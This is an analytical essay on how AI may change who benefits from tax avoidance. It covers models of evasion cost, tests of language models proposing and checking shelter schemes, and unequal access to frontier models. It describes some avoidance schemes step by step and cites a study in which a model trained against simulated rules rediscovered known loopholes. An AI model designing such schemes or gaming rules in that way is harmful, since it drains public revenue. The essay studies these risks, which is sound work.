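Suppose income is taxed at 30%, but hidden income is taxed at 60% if it is discovered. Hiding a dollar then saves money on average if the chance of detection is below 50%. At a 5% chance, the expected gain is 27 cents. Since real audit rates are well below 10%, the model seems to predict that nearly everyone cheats, which critics have called unrealistic. Sandmo replies that many people overestimate the risk, and that a bad conscience works like an extra tax on cheating. He also notes that the chance of detection is close to 100% for wages, because employers report them. A better adviser would not change a nurse's chance of being caught hiding wages.

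How much income someone hides depends on how much risk they will take. Under the usual assumptions, richer people hide more dollars because they can better afford the loss if they are caught, but they don't necessarily hide a larger share of their income. If everyone is willing to risk the same proportion of their income and faces the same odds, rich and poor people hide the same proportion.

### Paying for better odds

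Guyton and colleagues extend the model so that the chance of detection can differ between taxpayers. A taxpayer can lower it by paying a fixed cost, for example for an offshore company or a chain of partnerships. This cost is the same however much income is at stake.

For example, suppose an arrangement costs $60,000 and reduces the chance of detection from 11% to 1%. With a 60% rate on discovered income, that saves an average of 6 cents per hidden dollar, so the arrangement breaks even at $1 million of hidden income. It saves an average of $600,000 for someone hiding $10 million, but only $3,000 for someone hiding $50,000.

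Guyton and colleagues prove that above some level of income, it is always worth paying for concealment that auditors are less likely to detect, as long as the share of income people want to hide doesn't fall towards zero as they get richer. If a billionaire wanted to hide only $50,000, like the plumber, this concealment would be a waste of money. More frequent audits can also make it more attractive. If auditors can find income that people hide crudely but not income that they hide well, extra audits make only the crude method riskier, and the IRS audits the rich more often than most people.

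Cash is an exception, because hiding cash income costs almost nothing to set up. Self-employed people at all income levels are generally thought to do it. This suggests that people of modest means will also hide income when the fixed cost is close to zero, provided no one else reports that income to the tax authority.

The model also covers schemes that are arguably legal. The taxpayer's risk is then losing a legal challenge, so *p* becomes the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance of losing the dispute that follows. Large penalties are rare in such disputes. The fixed cost covers expenses such as a lawyer's opinion and well-kept records. AI could plausibly reduce this fixed cost more than the cost of an offshore account, since much of the work is reading rules and drafting documents.

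### What happens when the fixed cost falls

For someone considering a scheme, the calculation is roughly this:

**net gain = (tax saved per dollar − expected penalty per dollar) × shelterable income − fixed cost**

Shelterable income is the part of a person's income that the scheme can shelter from tax. The expected penalty is the chance that the scheme fails multiplied by everything the taxpayer then has to pay, including the original tax. If the net gain is negative, the person doesn't use the scheme.

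Suppose a scheme saves 20 cents per dollar sheltered and carries no risk of a penalty. If AI cuts its fixed cost from $500,000 to $5,000, the break-even point falls from $2.5 million of shelterable income to $25,000. The business owners in the table can shelter all their income, while the employee can shelter 2%.

| Person | Shelterable income | Net gain when the scheme costs $500,000 | Net gain when it costs $5,000 |
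|---|---|---|---|
| Owner earning $10 million | $10,000,000 | $1,500,000 (15% of income) | $1,995,000 (20%) |
| Owner earning $2.5 million | $2,500,000 | $0 | $495,000 (20%) |
| Owner earning $200,000 | $200,000 | Stays out | $35,000 (17.5%) |
| Employee earning $60,000 | $1,200 | Stays out | Stays out |

The gap in money between the richest owner and the one earning $200,000 grows from $1.5 million to $1.96 million, but as a share of income it shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 2.5. A gap of 17.5 points also opens between the lower-earning owner and the employee, who were level before. Comparing the top 1% with everyone else would combine these two changes and could easily hide both.

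The employee would save $240 a year in tax, so the scheme would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $20 a month, including the employee's time. Even if it were free, the employee would save 0.4% of income while the owners would save 20%, and cheaper advice can't close that part of the gap.

Relative to income, the price cut most benefits the owner earning $2.5 million, for whom the old price was just too high. Everyone richer saves the same $495,000 in fees, which is 0.05% of income for someone earning $1 billion. Who gains most therefore depends on what the scheme used to cost. If it cost $500,000, the main winners are people most of us would call rich, but if it cost $20,000, the break-even income was $100,000 and the main winners are people like the dentist.

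A 99% cut is also optimistic, because AI may do the research and drafting for almost nothing, but the client still has to pay for registering companies, or for a signed opinion from a firm that will defend it. If those items cost $100,000, the break-even point falls only to $500,000, and the owner earning $200,000 is still below it. Licensing rules could have a similar effect. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that restrictions on who may practise law could keep consumers from using what AI can do. Those restrictions would matter less to a company with its own legal department.

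Real schemes can also fail. Suppose a failed scheme costs the owner the 20 cents of tax plus 10 cents of interest and penalties per sheltered dollar. A scheme that fails 10% of the time is then worth an average of 17 cents per dollar, and one that fails half the time is worth 5 cents. With the less reliable scheme, the smaller owner's gain drops from $35,000 to $5,000. If the failure rate is above two-thirds, the scheme loses money on average even if the advice is free, so ordinary users need advice that is reasonably reliable as well as cheap.

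### When more computing finds a better scheme

The example so far assumes that everyone who pays gets the same scheme. But a well-resourced user might find a better one by running an AI system for longer or running many copies of it. Suppose the $5,000 scheme saves 20 cents per dollar, and each tenfold increase in spending on computing saves one more cent. The owner with $10 million would save an extra $100,000 by spending another $45,000. The owner with $200,000 would save only an extra $2,000 for the same spending, and so would stop at the $5,000 scheme. Someone with $1 billion would spend up to $5 million, for a scheme that saves 23 cents per dollar.

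This widens the gap by only a few cents per dollar, because each further cent costs ten times as much to find as the last. The gap would widen far more if the strongest systems could find kinds of schemes that cheap ones never find.

Researchers have studied a similar problem in the stock market, where new technology can make it cheaper to take part or cheaper to learn which shares to buy. In Mihet's model in *Financial Technology and the Inequality Gap*, cheaper participation reduces inequality and cheaper information increases it. An investor can apply the same information to $10,000 or to $10 million, so it is worth more to people with more money, and the same is true of a tax scheme.

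Evidence from American investors gives a reason to doubt that the upper middle will gain most from cheaper expertise. *Participation Reversal Puzzle*, by Mainardi, Mihet and a co-author, found that middle-wealth households left the market for risky assets after the mid-2000s, although financial technology kept getting cheaper. The paper attributes 49% of the decline after 2007 to technology, because wealthy investors bought more information, bid up prices and left lower returns for the uninformed. But tax schemes have no market price for the wealthy to bid up. If a dentist has a scheme that saves 20 cents per dollar, it still saves 20 cents when a billionaire finds one that saves 23. The billionaire's scheme could harm the dentist only indirectly, for example if its success led officials to tighten a rule that both of them used.

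Giving everyone the same system may not be enough either. *FinTech, investor sophistication and financial portfolio choices* used data on Italian households from 2004 to 2020 and found that better technology generally widened the gap in returns between sophisticated and unsophisticated investors. The gap narrowed only if everyone had access to the technology and a similar ability to use it.

### When the outcome depends on relative strength

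Anyone whose scheme is open to challenge may have to defend it against the tax authority. What matters then is how good the taxpayer's case is compared with the authority's. Economists often model such contests with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock:

**chance of winning = *x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)**

Here *x* is one side's spending, *y* is the other side's, and *r* measures how strongly spending decides the outcome. When *r* is 0, each side has an equal chance of winning. A side that spends 100 times as much as its opponent wins 91% of the time when *r* is 0.5 and 99% of the time when *r* is 1.

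If AI lets every dollar on both sides buy ten times as much work, the stronger side is still 100 times stronger and the odds stay the same. The two sides may not save money, because each can use the cheaper labour to produce more arguments that the other has to answer. Curl and colleagues similarly argue that lawsuits need not get cheaper when both sides adopt AI.

If AI instead gives everyone the same amount of help, the gap narrows. Suppose one side spends $100,000, the other spends $1,000, and AI gives each side $20,000 worth of work. The totals become $120,000 and $21,000, and with *r* at 1 the stronger side's chance of winning drops from 99% to 85%. A chatbot that helps someone who has no lawyer is close to this case, while a law firm that uses AI to get more out of each specialist is closer to the case where AI multiplies existing spending.

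In a tax dispute, a better chance of winning lowers the expected penalty per dollar. If officials put about the same effort into every case, a client who spends heavily faces a lower expected penalty than one who doesn't, which makes the scheme worth more to them. In practice officials put more effort into large cases, which offsets some of this advantage. The formula also leaves out the legal merits, and no amount of spending will win a deduction that the law plainly forbids. It fits best in grey areas, where the law could reasonably go either way.

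### What expertise alone does not provide

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), an essay on the American legal system, gives reasons to think that better advice would leave much of the advantage intact. Galanter distinguishes one-shotters, who seldom go to court, from repeat players, who handle many similar cases. Insurance companies, landlords and the IRS are repeat players, as is a corporation under constant audit or a promoter who sells the same scheme to 200 clients. Ordinary taxpayers are effectively one-shotters because, although they get a new tax bill every year, they can usually afford to dispute one at most.

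Repeat players have more expertise, and AI could supply some of it to everyone else. Galanter considered what would happen if one-shotters had good specialist lawyers. He thought this should overcome the gap in expertise, but that repeat players could still arrange transactions in advance, risk losing some cases to gain more over many, and influence the rules.

Planning matters a great deal in tax because the outcome often depends on contracts and records from years before the audit. Someone who first consults an AI system after getting a letter from the IRS can't honestly create those documents then.

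Suppose a scheme has a 60% chance of surviving a challenge, saves $100,000 if it survives, and costs $50,000 in penalties and fees if it fails. On average, it is worth $40,000. A family that uses twenty such schemes has about a 99% chance of coming out ahead, if the outcomes are independent. The dentist, with only one scheme, has a 40% chance of losing $50,000 and might sensibly refuse it even if the advice were free.

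Repeat players can also settle the cases they expect to set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one. Galanter cites research on disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later cases. A dealer who had lost a franchise mostly wanted the money.

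Delay helps whoever already has the money. A taxpayer who has claimed a doubtful deduction often keeps the tax saved during the dispute, whereas a worker claiming a refund has to wait for it. Galanter warned that more legal help for people who rarely go to court could mean more lawsuits and even longer delays. Abramowicz (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that court procedures depend partly on what lawyers cost, so if AI makes legal work cheaper, judges could adjust them and let more cases go to a verdict. But judges would have to make that change, and speeding up lawyers' work doesn't shorten the wait for a courtroom.

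Some of Galanter's examples support the view that AI will narrow the gap. When tenants in Detroit gained new legal defences against eviction, landlords still got everything they asked for in 97% of cases. Tenants raised the new defences in only 3%, although many more probably could have. AI that told tenants about a defence and drafted it might have helped a lot. Galanter also quotes a lawyer for welfare claimants who found that the welfare department could buy off a single case but had to change its practice when it faced a thousand. AI could make it much cheaper to bring a thousand similar claims.

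Galanter called his own claims speculative, and they remain disputed. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary on the essay and the research it inspired, objected that nobody had shown that repeat playing mattered in litigation, or even that the "haves" came out ahead. His list gives plausible reasons why equal expertise might not produce equal results, but no way to tell how large each effect is.

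### When officials close popular schemes first

If AI offers the same scheme to a million people, the treasury will notice the missing revenue. A scheme designed for one family may cost the treasury too little to attract attention, and fewer people know about it. Suppose officials close the $5,000 scheme after one year, while a private scheme costing $500,000 lasts for ten. Over the decade, the owner earning $200,000 a year saves $35,000, or less than 2% of income. The owner earning $10 million a year saves $19.5 million, or 19.5%. The smaller owner still does better than before AI, but the gap between them is almost as wide as it was.

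Popularity can also protect a loophole, because politicians have a reason to leave an arrangement alone when voters benefit from it. In 1980, Congress allowed banks across the country to offer NOW accounts, which had begun as a way around the rules. Secrecy helps a scheme last, and so do well-organised defenders, as with carried interest.

A tax authority can also end up helping the rich through how it divides its auditors' time, even if it closes no schemes. In a second model, Guyton and colleagues assume that the authority has a fixed budget and that high-income taxpayers cost more to audit because they hide income better or fight harder. The authority responds by auditing fewer of them, and in some circumstances it audits more low-income people instead. AI could have the same effect if it helps wealthy taxpayers produce longer and more complicated defences. The effect would be smaller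 if auditors used AI to get through those defences faster.

### Which conditions lead to which result

If AI only reduces the fixed cost, upper-middle earners like the dentist gain most as a share of income. Employees would gain as much only if AI helped them get money they can claim without owning assets, such as tax credits. The wealthy gain most if their schemes last longer, win more disputes or improve with extra computing.

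The table lists the conditions for each result, with the gap measured as a share of income. The conditions need not all hold at once, and the result may differ between rules. For example, AI could narrow the gap in unclaimed tax credits while widening it in partnership tax.

| | AI narrows the gap | The upper middle gains most | AI widens the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps people out now | They don't know what they can claim, or can't manage the paperwork | They own suitable assets but advice costs too much | They have little or nothing to shelter |
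| How far the fixed cost falls | Almost to zero, including the user's time | Far enough for small business owners, but not for employees | Only research gets cheaper, while set-up and signed opinions stay expensive |
| What extra computing adds | Very little | Little beyond what cheap systems offer | Steadily better schemes, or kinds that cheap systems can't find |
| What AI does in disputes | Gives everyone a similar amount of help | Matters little, because officials seldom challenge the schemes | Multiplies what each side already spends |
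| Which schemes officials close | Private ones as quickly as popular ones | Few of either | Popular ones first |

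## Testing whether AI can find and check tax avoidance schemes

Cheaper expertise won't help people exploit the rules unless AI can come up with schemes that work. The American court case *Summa Holdings* involved one that did. Congress had long let exporters set up companies that pay no tax on the export commissions they receive. In 1997 it created the Roth IRA, a retirement account in which investments grow tax-free. Some owners of exporting businesses then had their Roth IRAs own one of these export companies. The business deducted the commissions it paid to the company, and the money could grow untaxed in the account. The IRS challenged the arrangement, and in 2017 an appeals court sided with the taxpayers.

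To find this scheme, an AI system would have to read both sets of rules, notice that combining them could save tax, and propose the steps. It would then have to check those steps against the rest of tax law. Most combinations of rules save no tax or are blocked by another rule, so the system would have to reject nearly everything it proposed.

### A plan to search all of tax law

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) used the case to argue for software that would search the text of the law for such schemes. At the time, most people who applied AI to tax enforcement looked for suspicious patterns in tax returns, so they could find a scheme only after taxpayers had used it. The statutes and regulations run to about 13 million words, and courts have decided more than 50,000 federal tax cases, so no lawyer can know every way of combining two parts of them.

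The search is large even for a computer. Suppose there are 100,000 authorities (statutes, regulations, rulings and court decisions) and each scheme combines two of them. Checking one draft ruling against existing law takes 100,000 comparisons, which a government office could run before issuing the ruling. Checking every existing pair takes about 5 billion. If schemes combine three authorities, there are about 167 trillion groups to check. Good shortcuts would help, but Blair-Stanek and colleagues still expected a search of existing law to need a lot of computing power. They thought tax advisers could pay for it more easily than academics or the IRS.

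They therefore warned that a large accounting or law firm might build the tool first and quietly use it to cut its best clients' taxes. They wanted the IRS to make taxpayers report any scheme that they or their advisers found with AI tools unavailable to the public. In 2022 they wrote that the necessary AI did not exist, unless a firm had built it and kept it secret.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also suggested having software propose schemes and lawyers check them, because lawyers are good at judging whether a scheme is plausible but bad at foreseeing how someone might misuse a rule. They therefore preferred software that misses few schemes, even if many of its proposals fail. The drawback is that lawyers then have to weed out many of the failures, and many tax specialists charge more than $1,000 an hour.

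### Turning the law into a program

Rejecting a proposed scheme takes less work if a computer can calculate the tax. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) tried this on the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* They translated selected American, Irish, Dutch, Bermudian and EU rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. Their simulated company could set up a subsidiary, license its patent to another company in the group, or transfer the patent. A search program tried thousands of sequences of these moves and calculated the profit after tax.

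The complete plans fell into groups with clearly different profits, although every plan did the same business in the same four countries. If the rules had no loopholes, all the plans should have kept about the same profit. Plans in the most profitable group applied two Dutch provisions about three times each, while plans in the other groups seldom used them. This difference revealed the Dutch half of the scheme but not the Irish half. A second program found the Irish half by looking for features that the most profitable plans had in common. In those plans, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the other companies.

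A system like this can't invent a deduction, because every saving has to follow from a rule in the program. But the researchers knew which scheme they were looking for when they chose the rules and moves, so their search was far easier than searching a whole tax code would be. Someone also has to translate the law into code. Fratrič and colleagues call this the main bottleneck, because even the larger language models they tried didn't do it well enough.

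A flaw in a statute may also be useless to taxpayers. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, studied a section of the tax code that exempts part of the profit from selling a home. For some married couples, the section can be read in two ways that give different limits on the exemption. OpenAI's GPT-4o detected this known inconsistency with only one of three prompting strategies, while a Prolog version of the section detected it reliably. But the IRS had already settled the matter in a regulation, so a program containing only the statute would report a loophole that no longer existed.

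### What happened with 36 known schemes

The apparently novel strategy came from the most direct test of language models. For that test, Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected 36 known American schemes, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of transactions it considers abusive. The public descriptions leave out details a taxpayer would need, so working out and verifying each scheme took an expert at least nine hours. At $1,000 an hour, the whole set would have cost at least $324,000.

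For each scheme, the researchers wrote down the relevant extracts from the law, the taxpayer's starting facts, the goal, the steps and a legal analysis. They also made a broken version by changing one step so that the scheme would certainly fail.

The models had to judge each scheme by two standards. A scheme is "viable" if it has a reasonable basis in the law, and a taxpayer who discloses such a scheme may avoid penalties. It is "correct" if it would hold up in court. Many real schemes are viable but not correct, and people who use them hope the IRS never examines them. The table shows how many of the 36 schemes each model accepted when it did not have the expert's analysis.

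| Model | Real schemes judged viable | Broken schemes judged viable | Real schemes judged correct | Broken schemes judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 | 12 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 35 | 20 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 34 | 14 | 31 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 36 | 31 | 26 | 11 |

An expert would have accepted none of the broken schemes. Llama, a simpler model included for comparison, accepted nearly every scheme as viable. The other three models accepted between a third and just over half of the broken ones.

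The zeros in the last column overstate how well the models catch errors, because the researchers rewrote the broken steps until the three stronger models rejected every one as incorrect. Before that, the models often accepted broken schemes by assuming helpful facts they hadn't been given. The rewriting probably made the flaws easier to spot under the "viable" standard too, so 12, 20 and 14 may also make the models look better than they are. For the real schemes, a high "correct" count isn't necessarily a good score, because the IRS disputes most of them.

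The models also made the opposite mistake. Gemini rejected some sound reasoning because it didn't account for the rule that an American company pays no tax on dividends from an American subsidiary it wholly owns.

Next, the researchers blanked out one step of a scheme at a time and asked the models to fill it in. In the best result, the answers fully matched slightly more than half of the missing steps.

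Two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5, also wrote complete schemes from only the law, the starting facts and the goal. A tax expert graded the results from 0 to 3. A scheme earned a 3 if it worked under the law provided, met the goal and made basic commercial sense, even if it was nothing like the known scheme. o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 of 36 attempts and Claude 3.5 on 7 of 36, or a quarter of the attempts overall. But each prompt contained the provisions that a known scheme combines. In a real search, picking those out of millions of words would be a large part of the work.

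Other models then graded a sample of these schemes with the same instructions as the expert. On a scale where 1 means two graders rank the schemes identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated, o3 and Gemini 2.5 each scored 0.48 against the expert, and Claude 4 scored 0.30. Claude 4 never gave a scheme a grade of zero, and it graded half of the schemes more generously than the expert. Automatic grading had worked much better for the blanked-out steps, with a score of 0.89, but there the grader could compare each answer with the original step, and a new scheme has no correct answer to compare against.

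Poor checking does more harm in a wider search. Suppose a system proposes 100,000 schemes, of which 100 would work. If a checker accepts all the good ones and a third of the bad ones, roughly the share of broken schemes that o3 accepted, lawyers would have 33,400 to read. At one hour each and $1,000 an hour, their review would cost $334,000 for every scheme that works. If the checker wrongly accepted only one bad scheme in 1,000, it would cost about $2,000. A firm that wants to search the whole tax code may therefore gain more from improving the checker than from improving the schemes the system proposes.

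### The scheme that looked new

Blair-Stanek and colleagues could find no match for one of o1-preview's top-graded schemes in court decisions, IRS documents or elsewhere. The scheme uses a common trust fund, in which a bank pools the money of several trusts, and a straddle, a pair of bets arranged so that one gains whatever the other loses.

Suppose the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one bet gains $10 million while the other loses $10 million. The fund closes the losing bet first, which puts $9 million of losses on the taxpayer's return. The other participants then add enough money to cut the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same year, the fund closes the winning bet, and only $1 million of the gain goes to the taxpayer. The taxpayer can claim a net loss of $8 million, although the two bets cancelled out. Congress has restricted straddles in which people take the loss in one year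 and leave the gain for later, but here both fall in the same year.

The other participants would have to report $8 million of gains that they hadn't really made. They would presumably agree only if they paid little or no tax, or if the taxpayer shared the savings with them.

In their November 2025 article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, the researchers say that the scheme would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS. They still consider it a warning about the risk to tax revenue.

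The expert gave this scheme a 3 because it worked under the extracts in the prompt, but the same team doubted that a judge would accept it. A judge might, for example, disregard steps whose only purpose is to save tax. The same doubt applies to the other grades, so probably fewer than a quarter of the models' schemes would have saved any tax after a challenge. We also can't be sure that the scheme was new, because advisers keep their best ideas confidential.

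### What newer models can do

Blair-Stanek and colleagues published the final version of their paper in March 2026, but the two models that wrote complete schemes date from 2024 and the stronger checkers from 2025. All of them are far behind the models of late 2026. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. Newer tests cover only parts of the job. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the experiment because the team has released only five of the schemes. It shares the rest under agreement with researchers who want to fight tax avoidance, partly to keep the schemes away from people who would use AI to design more.

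One of those parts is research. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests models on 193 questions like those a large company's tax department handles. Tax professionals wrote the questions and a checklist for each answer, averaging about 24 points. The models could search the web and look up the law. In September 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 78%, but it satisfied every point on the checklist for only 49% of the questions. Each question cost about $13 and took about half an hour.

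The models mostly lost points by leaving things out. In one question, about how New York and California treat a tax credit for business partners, 11 of 18 models failed to explain what happens in New York when a partner has credits from several firms. Such an omission may do little harm in a general memo, but missing a single rule can make a tax avoidance scheme fail. However, Vals AI's standard for a fully correct answer is strict, and an AI model did the grading, so the 49% doesn't mean that half of the answers would have misled a client.

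Vals AI also ran an earlier test of tax questions, which it has retired. Grok 3, a much older model, and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored about 76% on it. The similar scores probably reflect the test's limits more than a lack of progress in AI.

An AI system that files a tax return has to get the client's facts right. In *TaxLab*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab, the model has to notice what information is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for it. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the nine models tested, getting every checked entry right on 64% of returns.

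Other researchers have used SARA, a set of short tax cases in which a model applies sections of the US tax code to invented people. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found signs that some models had memorised the cases, so they changed the figures in the cases and the law. On yes-or-no questions that require a calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99% to 75%. Some of that fall may be because the new questions were harder, since their wrong amounts differed from the right ones by only 1–5%. When the model only translated the facts into Prolog, and a program applied rules that people had coded, accuracy stayed at 98%.

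Models have still improved a lot. When they had to calculate the exact tax from the changed figures, GPT-4o was right 15% of the time and the newer GPT-5.1 66%. The models of late 2026 are probably better than o1-preview at writing schemes, but we can't tell from these results how much better.

There is some encouraging evidence that AI can check the facts of a tax case. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into SARA cases, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. Four models that did well on normal cases ignored the contradiction and gave the original answer 63–76% of the time. When asked only to check the facts, the same models caught 75–83% of the contradictions. A system could therefore reject more bad inputs with one extra, cheap request. However, noticing that two sentences contradict each other is much easier than noticing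 that a scheme conflicts with a court decision nobody has mentioned.

The closest newer test of loophole-finding mostly covers rules other than tax. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, took 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as share trading by company insiders, drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a small model by trial and error to score as well as possible in a simulation of each set. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61% of those the amendments had closed. Without this training, it found 54% by writing a large number of strategies.

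This suggests that AI already makes it easy to propose loopholes, since anyone can download the model that Liu and colleagues used. But those loopholes and their fixes were public knowledge, so they may have been in the model's training data. The simulation also rewarded strategies without checking whether a judge would accept them. The model did poorly when the researchers asked it to review the loopholes it had found, flagging only 37% as exploitative. Liu and colleagues say that human experts have to verify any loophole a model proposes before anyone acts on it.

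Schneier's comparison with software is weaker here too, because an AI system can often find out within seconds whether an attack on a program works, while a tax adviser may wait years for a court to rule on a scheme, or never get a ruling.

### From a scheme on paper to tax saved

In 2008 the IRS warned about a scheme that shows how much work remains after someone has the idea. Suppose an American has $8 million of capital gains. An adviser finds a foreigner who doesn't pay US tax and owns an asset that cost $10 million but is now worth $2 million. The foreigner puts the asset into a trust, and the American pays $2 million to become its beneficiary. The asset then moves to a second trust, which the law treats as the American's own, and that trust sells it for $2 million. The American gets the $2 million back and claims an $8 million loss, which would save about $1.9 million in tax at a 23.8%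 rate.

A language model needs only a few sections of the tax code to describe this scheme. To carry it out, the client needs large gains, a foreigner with the right kind of loss, two trusts with carefully worded powers and a buyer for the asset. AI can search the client's records for suitable assets and draft the trust documents. Blair-Stanek and colleagues pointed out that a lawyer would still have to confirm that a real trust can have the powers the scheme assumes. Access to AI also doesn't give the client a contact with a suitable loss, but a bank or advisory firm with clients in many countries may already have one.

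Clients who try something this aggressive usually want a written opinion from a lawyer. If the scheme fails, the opinion can help show that they acted in good faith, which may spare them penalties. AI can write a first draft in minutes, but the lawyer who signs the final opinion risks a lawsuit and a damaged reputation, and part of the fee pays for that risk.

The client must also be willing to face an audit. Suppose a scheme saves $1 million but would lose four out of five challenges, and a client who loses has to pay $1.3 million in tax, interest and penalties. If the IRS examines 5% of the returns that use the scheme, it is worth an average of $948,000 before fees. If clients have to report the scheme and the IRS therefore examines 75% of those returns, the average falls to $220,000, which fees could easily use up. Clients who fail to report it risk separate penalties.

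The table shows which parts of the work AI makes cheaper.

| Part of the work | What AI can do | What remains expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the law | Most of it, for a few dollars per question | Making sure that nothing is missing |
| Proposing steps | Most of it | Very little |
| Rejecting schemes that fail | Catch many of the obvious failures | A specialist's judgement on the rest |
| Matching a scheme to the client | Read records and ask questions | Owning the right assets |
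| Setting up companies and trusts | Draft the documents | Registration, trustees and bank accounts |
| Obtaining a legal opinion | Write a first draft | A signature from someone who is liable for it |
| Finding counterparties | Little | Contacts, and a share of the savings |
| Surviving an audit | Help to draft replies | Tax, interest and penalties if the scheme fails |

Advisers are already using AI for the first of these. The share of tax practitioners who use it for research nearly doubled in a year, according to *Tax research AI usage doubles, more considering alternative billing* (Gaetano, 2026). An hour with a specialist who charges $1,000 an hour costs about as much as 76 questions to Claude Fable 5.1. The practitioners are also exploring alternatives to their usual billing, so clients may not receive all of the savings. A firm that charges a fixed fee for a scheme could keep the difference.

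How much AI lowers the total cost depends on the scheme. Research and drafting are only part of the cost of the scheme with the two trusts, and wealthy clients and their advisers can already arrange most of the rest. But some schemes, such as paying a deductible bill early or choosing which shares to sell before the end of the year, need no counterparty, new company or signed opinion. Advice may be nearly the whole cost of those schemes, so a dentist with a chatbot could use them almost as easily as a billionaire.

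## Establishing who can use the most capable systems, and at what cost

A dentist and a billionaire can both ask a chatbot about tax, but the billionaire may get better help. The billionaire's advisers might have a stronger model, and have it months earlier. They can let it work on one problem for days, give it the family's complete financial records, and pay a lawyer to check what it writes. These differences make up the access gap, and they need to be measured separately because some are closing much faster than others.

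### Which models, and who had them first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to sell the model to the general public. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners that received it, most of them technology companies, and mentions more than 40 other organisations without naming them. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

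One of the 11 was a bank, JPMorganChase. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup reportedly had the model too (Starling Insights, *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI*, 2026). In mid-April, British financial institutions expected to get it within days (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). Smaller American banks had to rely on the partners to warn them about flaws in shared software. JPMorganChase could not formally warn them until Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms (American Banker, *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*).

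Some of the largest financial firms therefore had a stronger model before their smaller competitors. But none of the 11 named partners was a law or accounting firm, and the partners received the model for security work. Schneier suspects that investment banks are secretly using AI to analyze tax codes. Early access would have made that easier, but it isn't evidence that any bank did so.

The US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and customers did not regain access until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A week into the withdrawal, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, gave it a slightly less than even chance of ending by 1 July. An adviser who had built a service on Fable 5 would have had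 to find a substitute without knowing how long it would be needed.

Google restricted a model for an even shorter time. On 28 October it gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cybersecurity teams, and 13 days later *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that developers, businesses and consumers could use it. Those who had to wait missed little. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Carbon scored 59 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5.

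The latest restriction has no end date. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage, though the six weeks in its headline refer to a separate delay in training the next model. Anthropic also runs a programme that promises approved security professionals new models as they appear. If it keeps that promise during the pause, the gap in access between approved organisations and everyone else will widen.

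These filters do little to restrict the use of AI for tax avoidance. The ones on Fable 5 covered hacking, biological research and attempts to copy the model, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. An adviser who can use a released model can therefore ask it for loopholes.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

AI companies also have models that no customer can use. Anthropic's staff rely heavily on one called Model 2 for coding and other work, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The test is weak evidence of skill at tax work, but a laboratory that wanted to search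 for loopholes on its own behalf could use a better model than its customers have.

| Model | Who could use it in 2026 | How long others had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from April, and 150 more from June | Anthropic planned no general release |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers from 12 June | 19 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cybersecurity teams from 28 October | 13 days |
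| Model 2 | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic planned no release |

The last column overstates the gap for Mythos Preview and Model 2, because customers can buy a similar model from a competitor. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. British government testers had already found that a public OpenAI model was comparable to it at finding software flaws. Amodei has written that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

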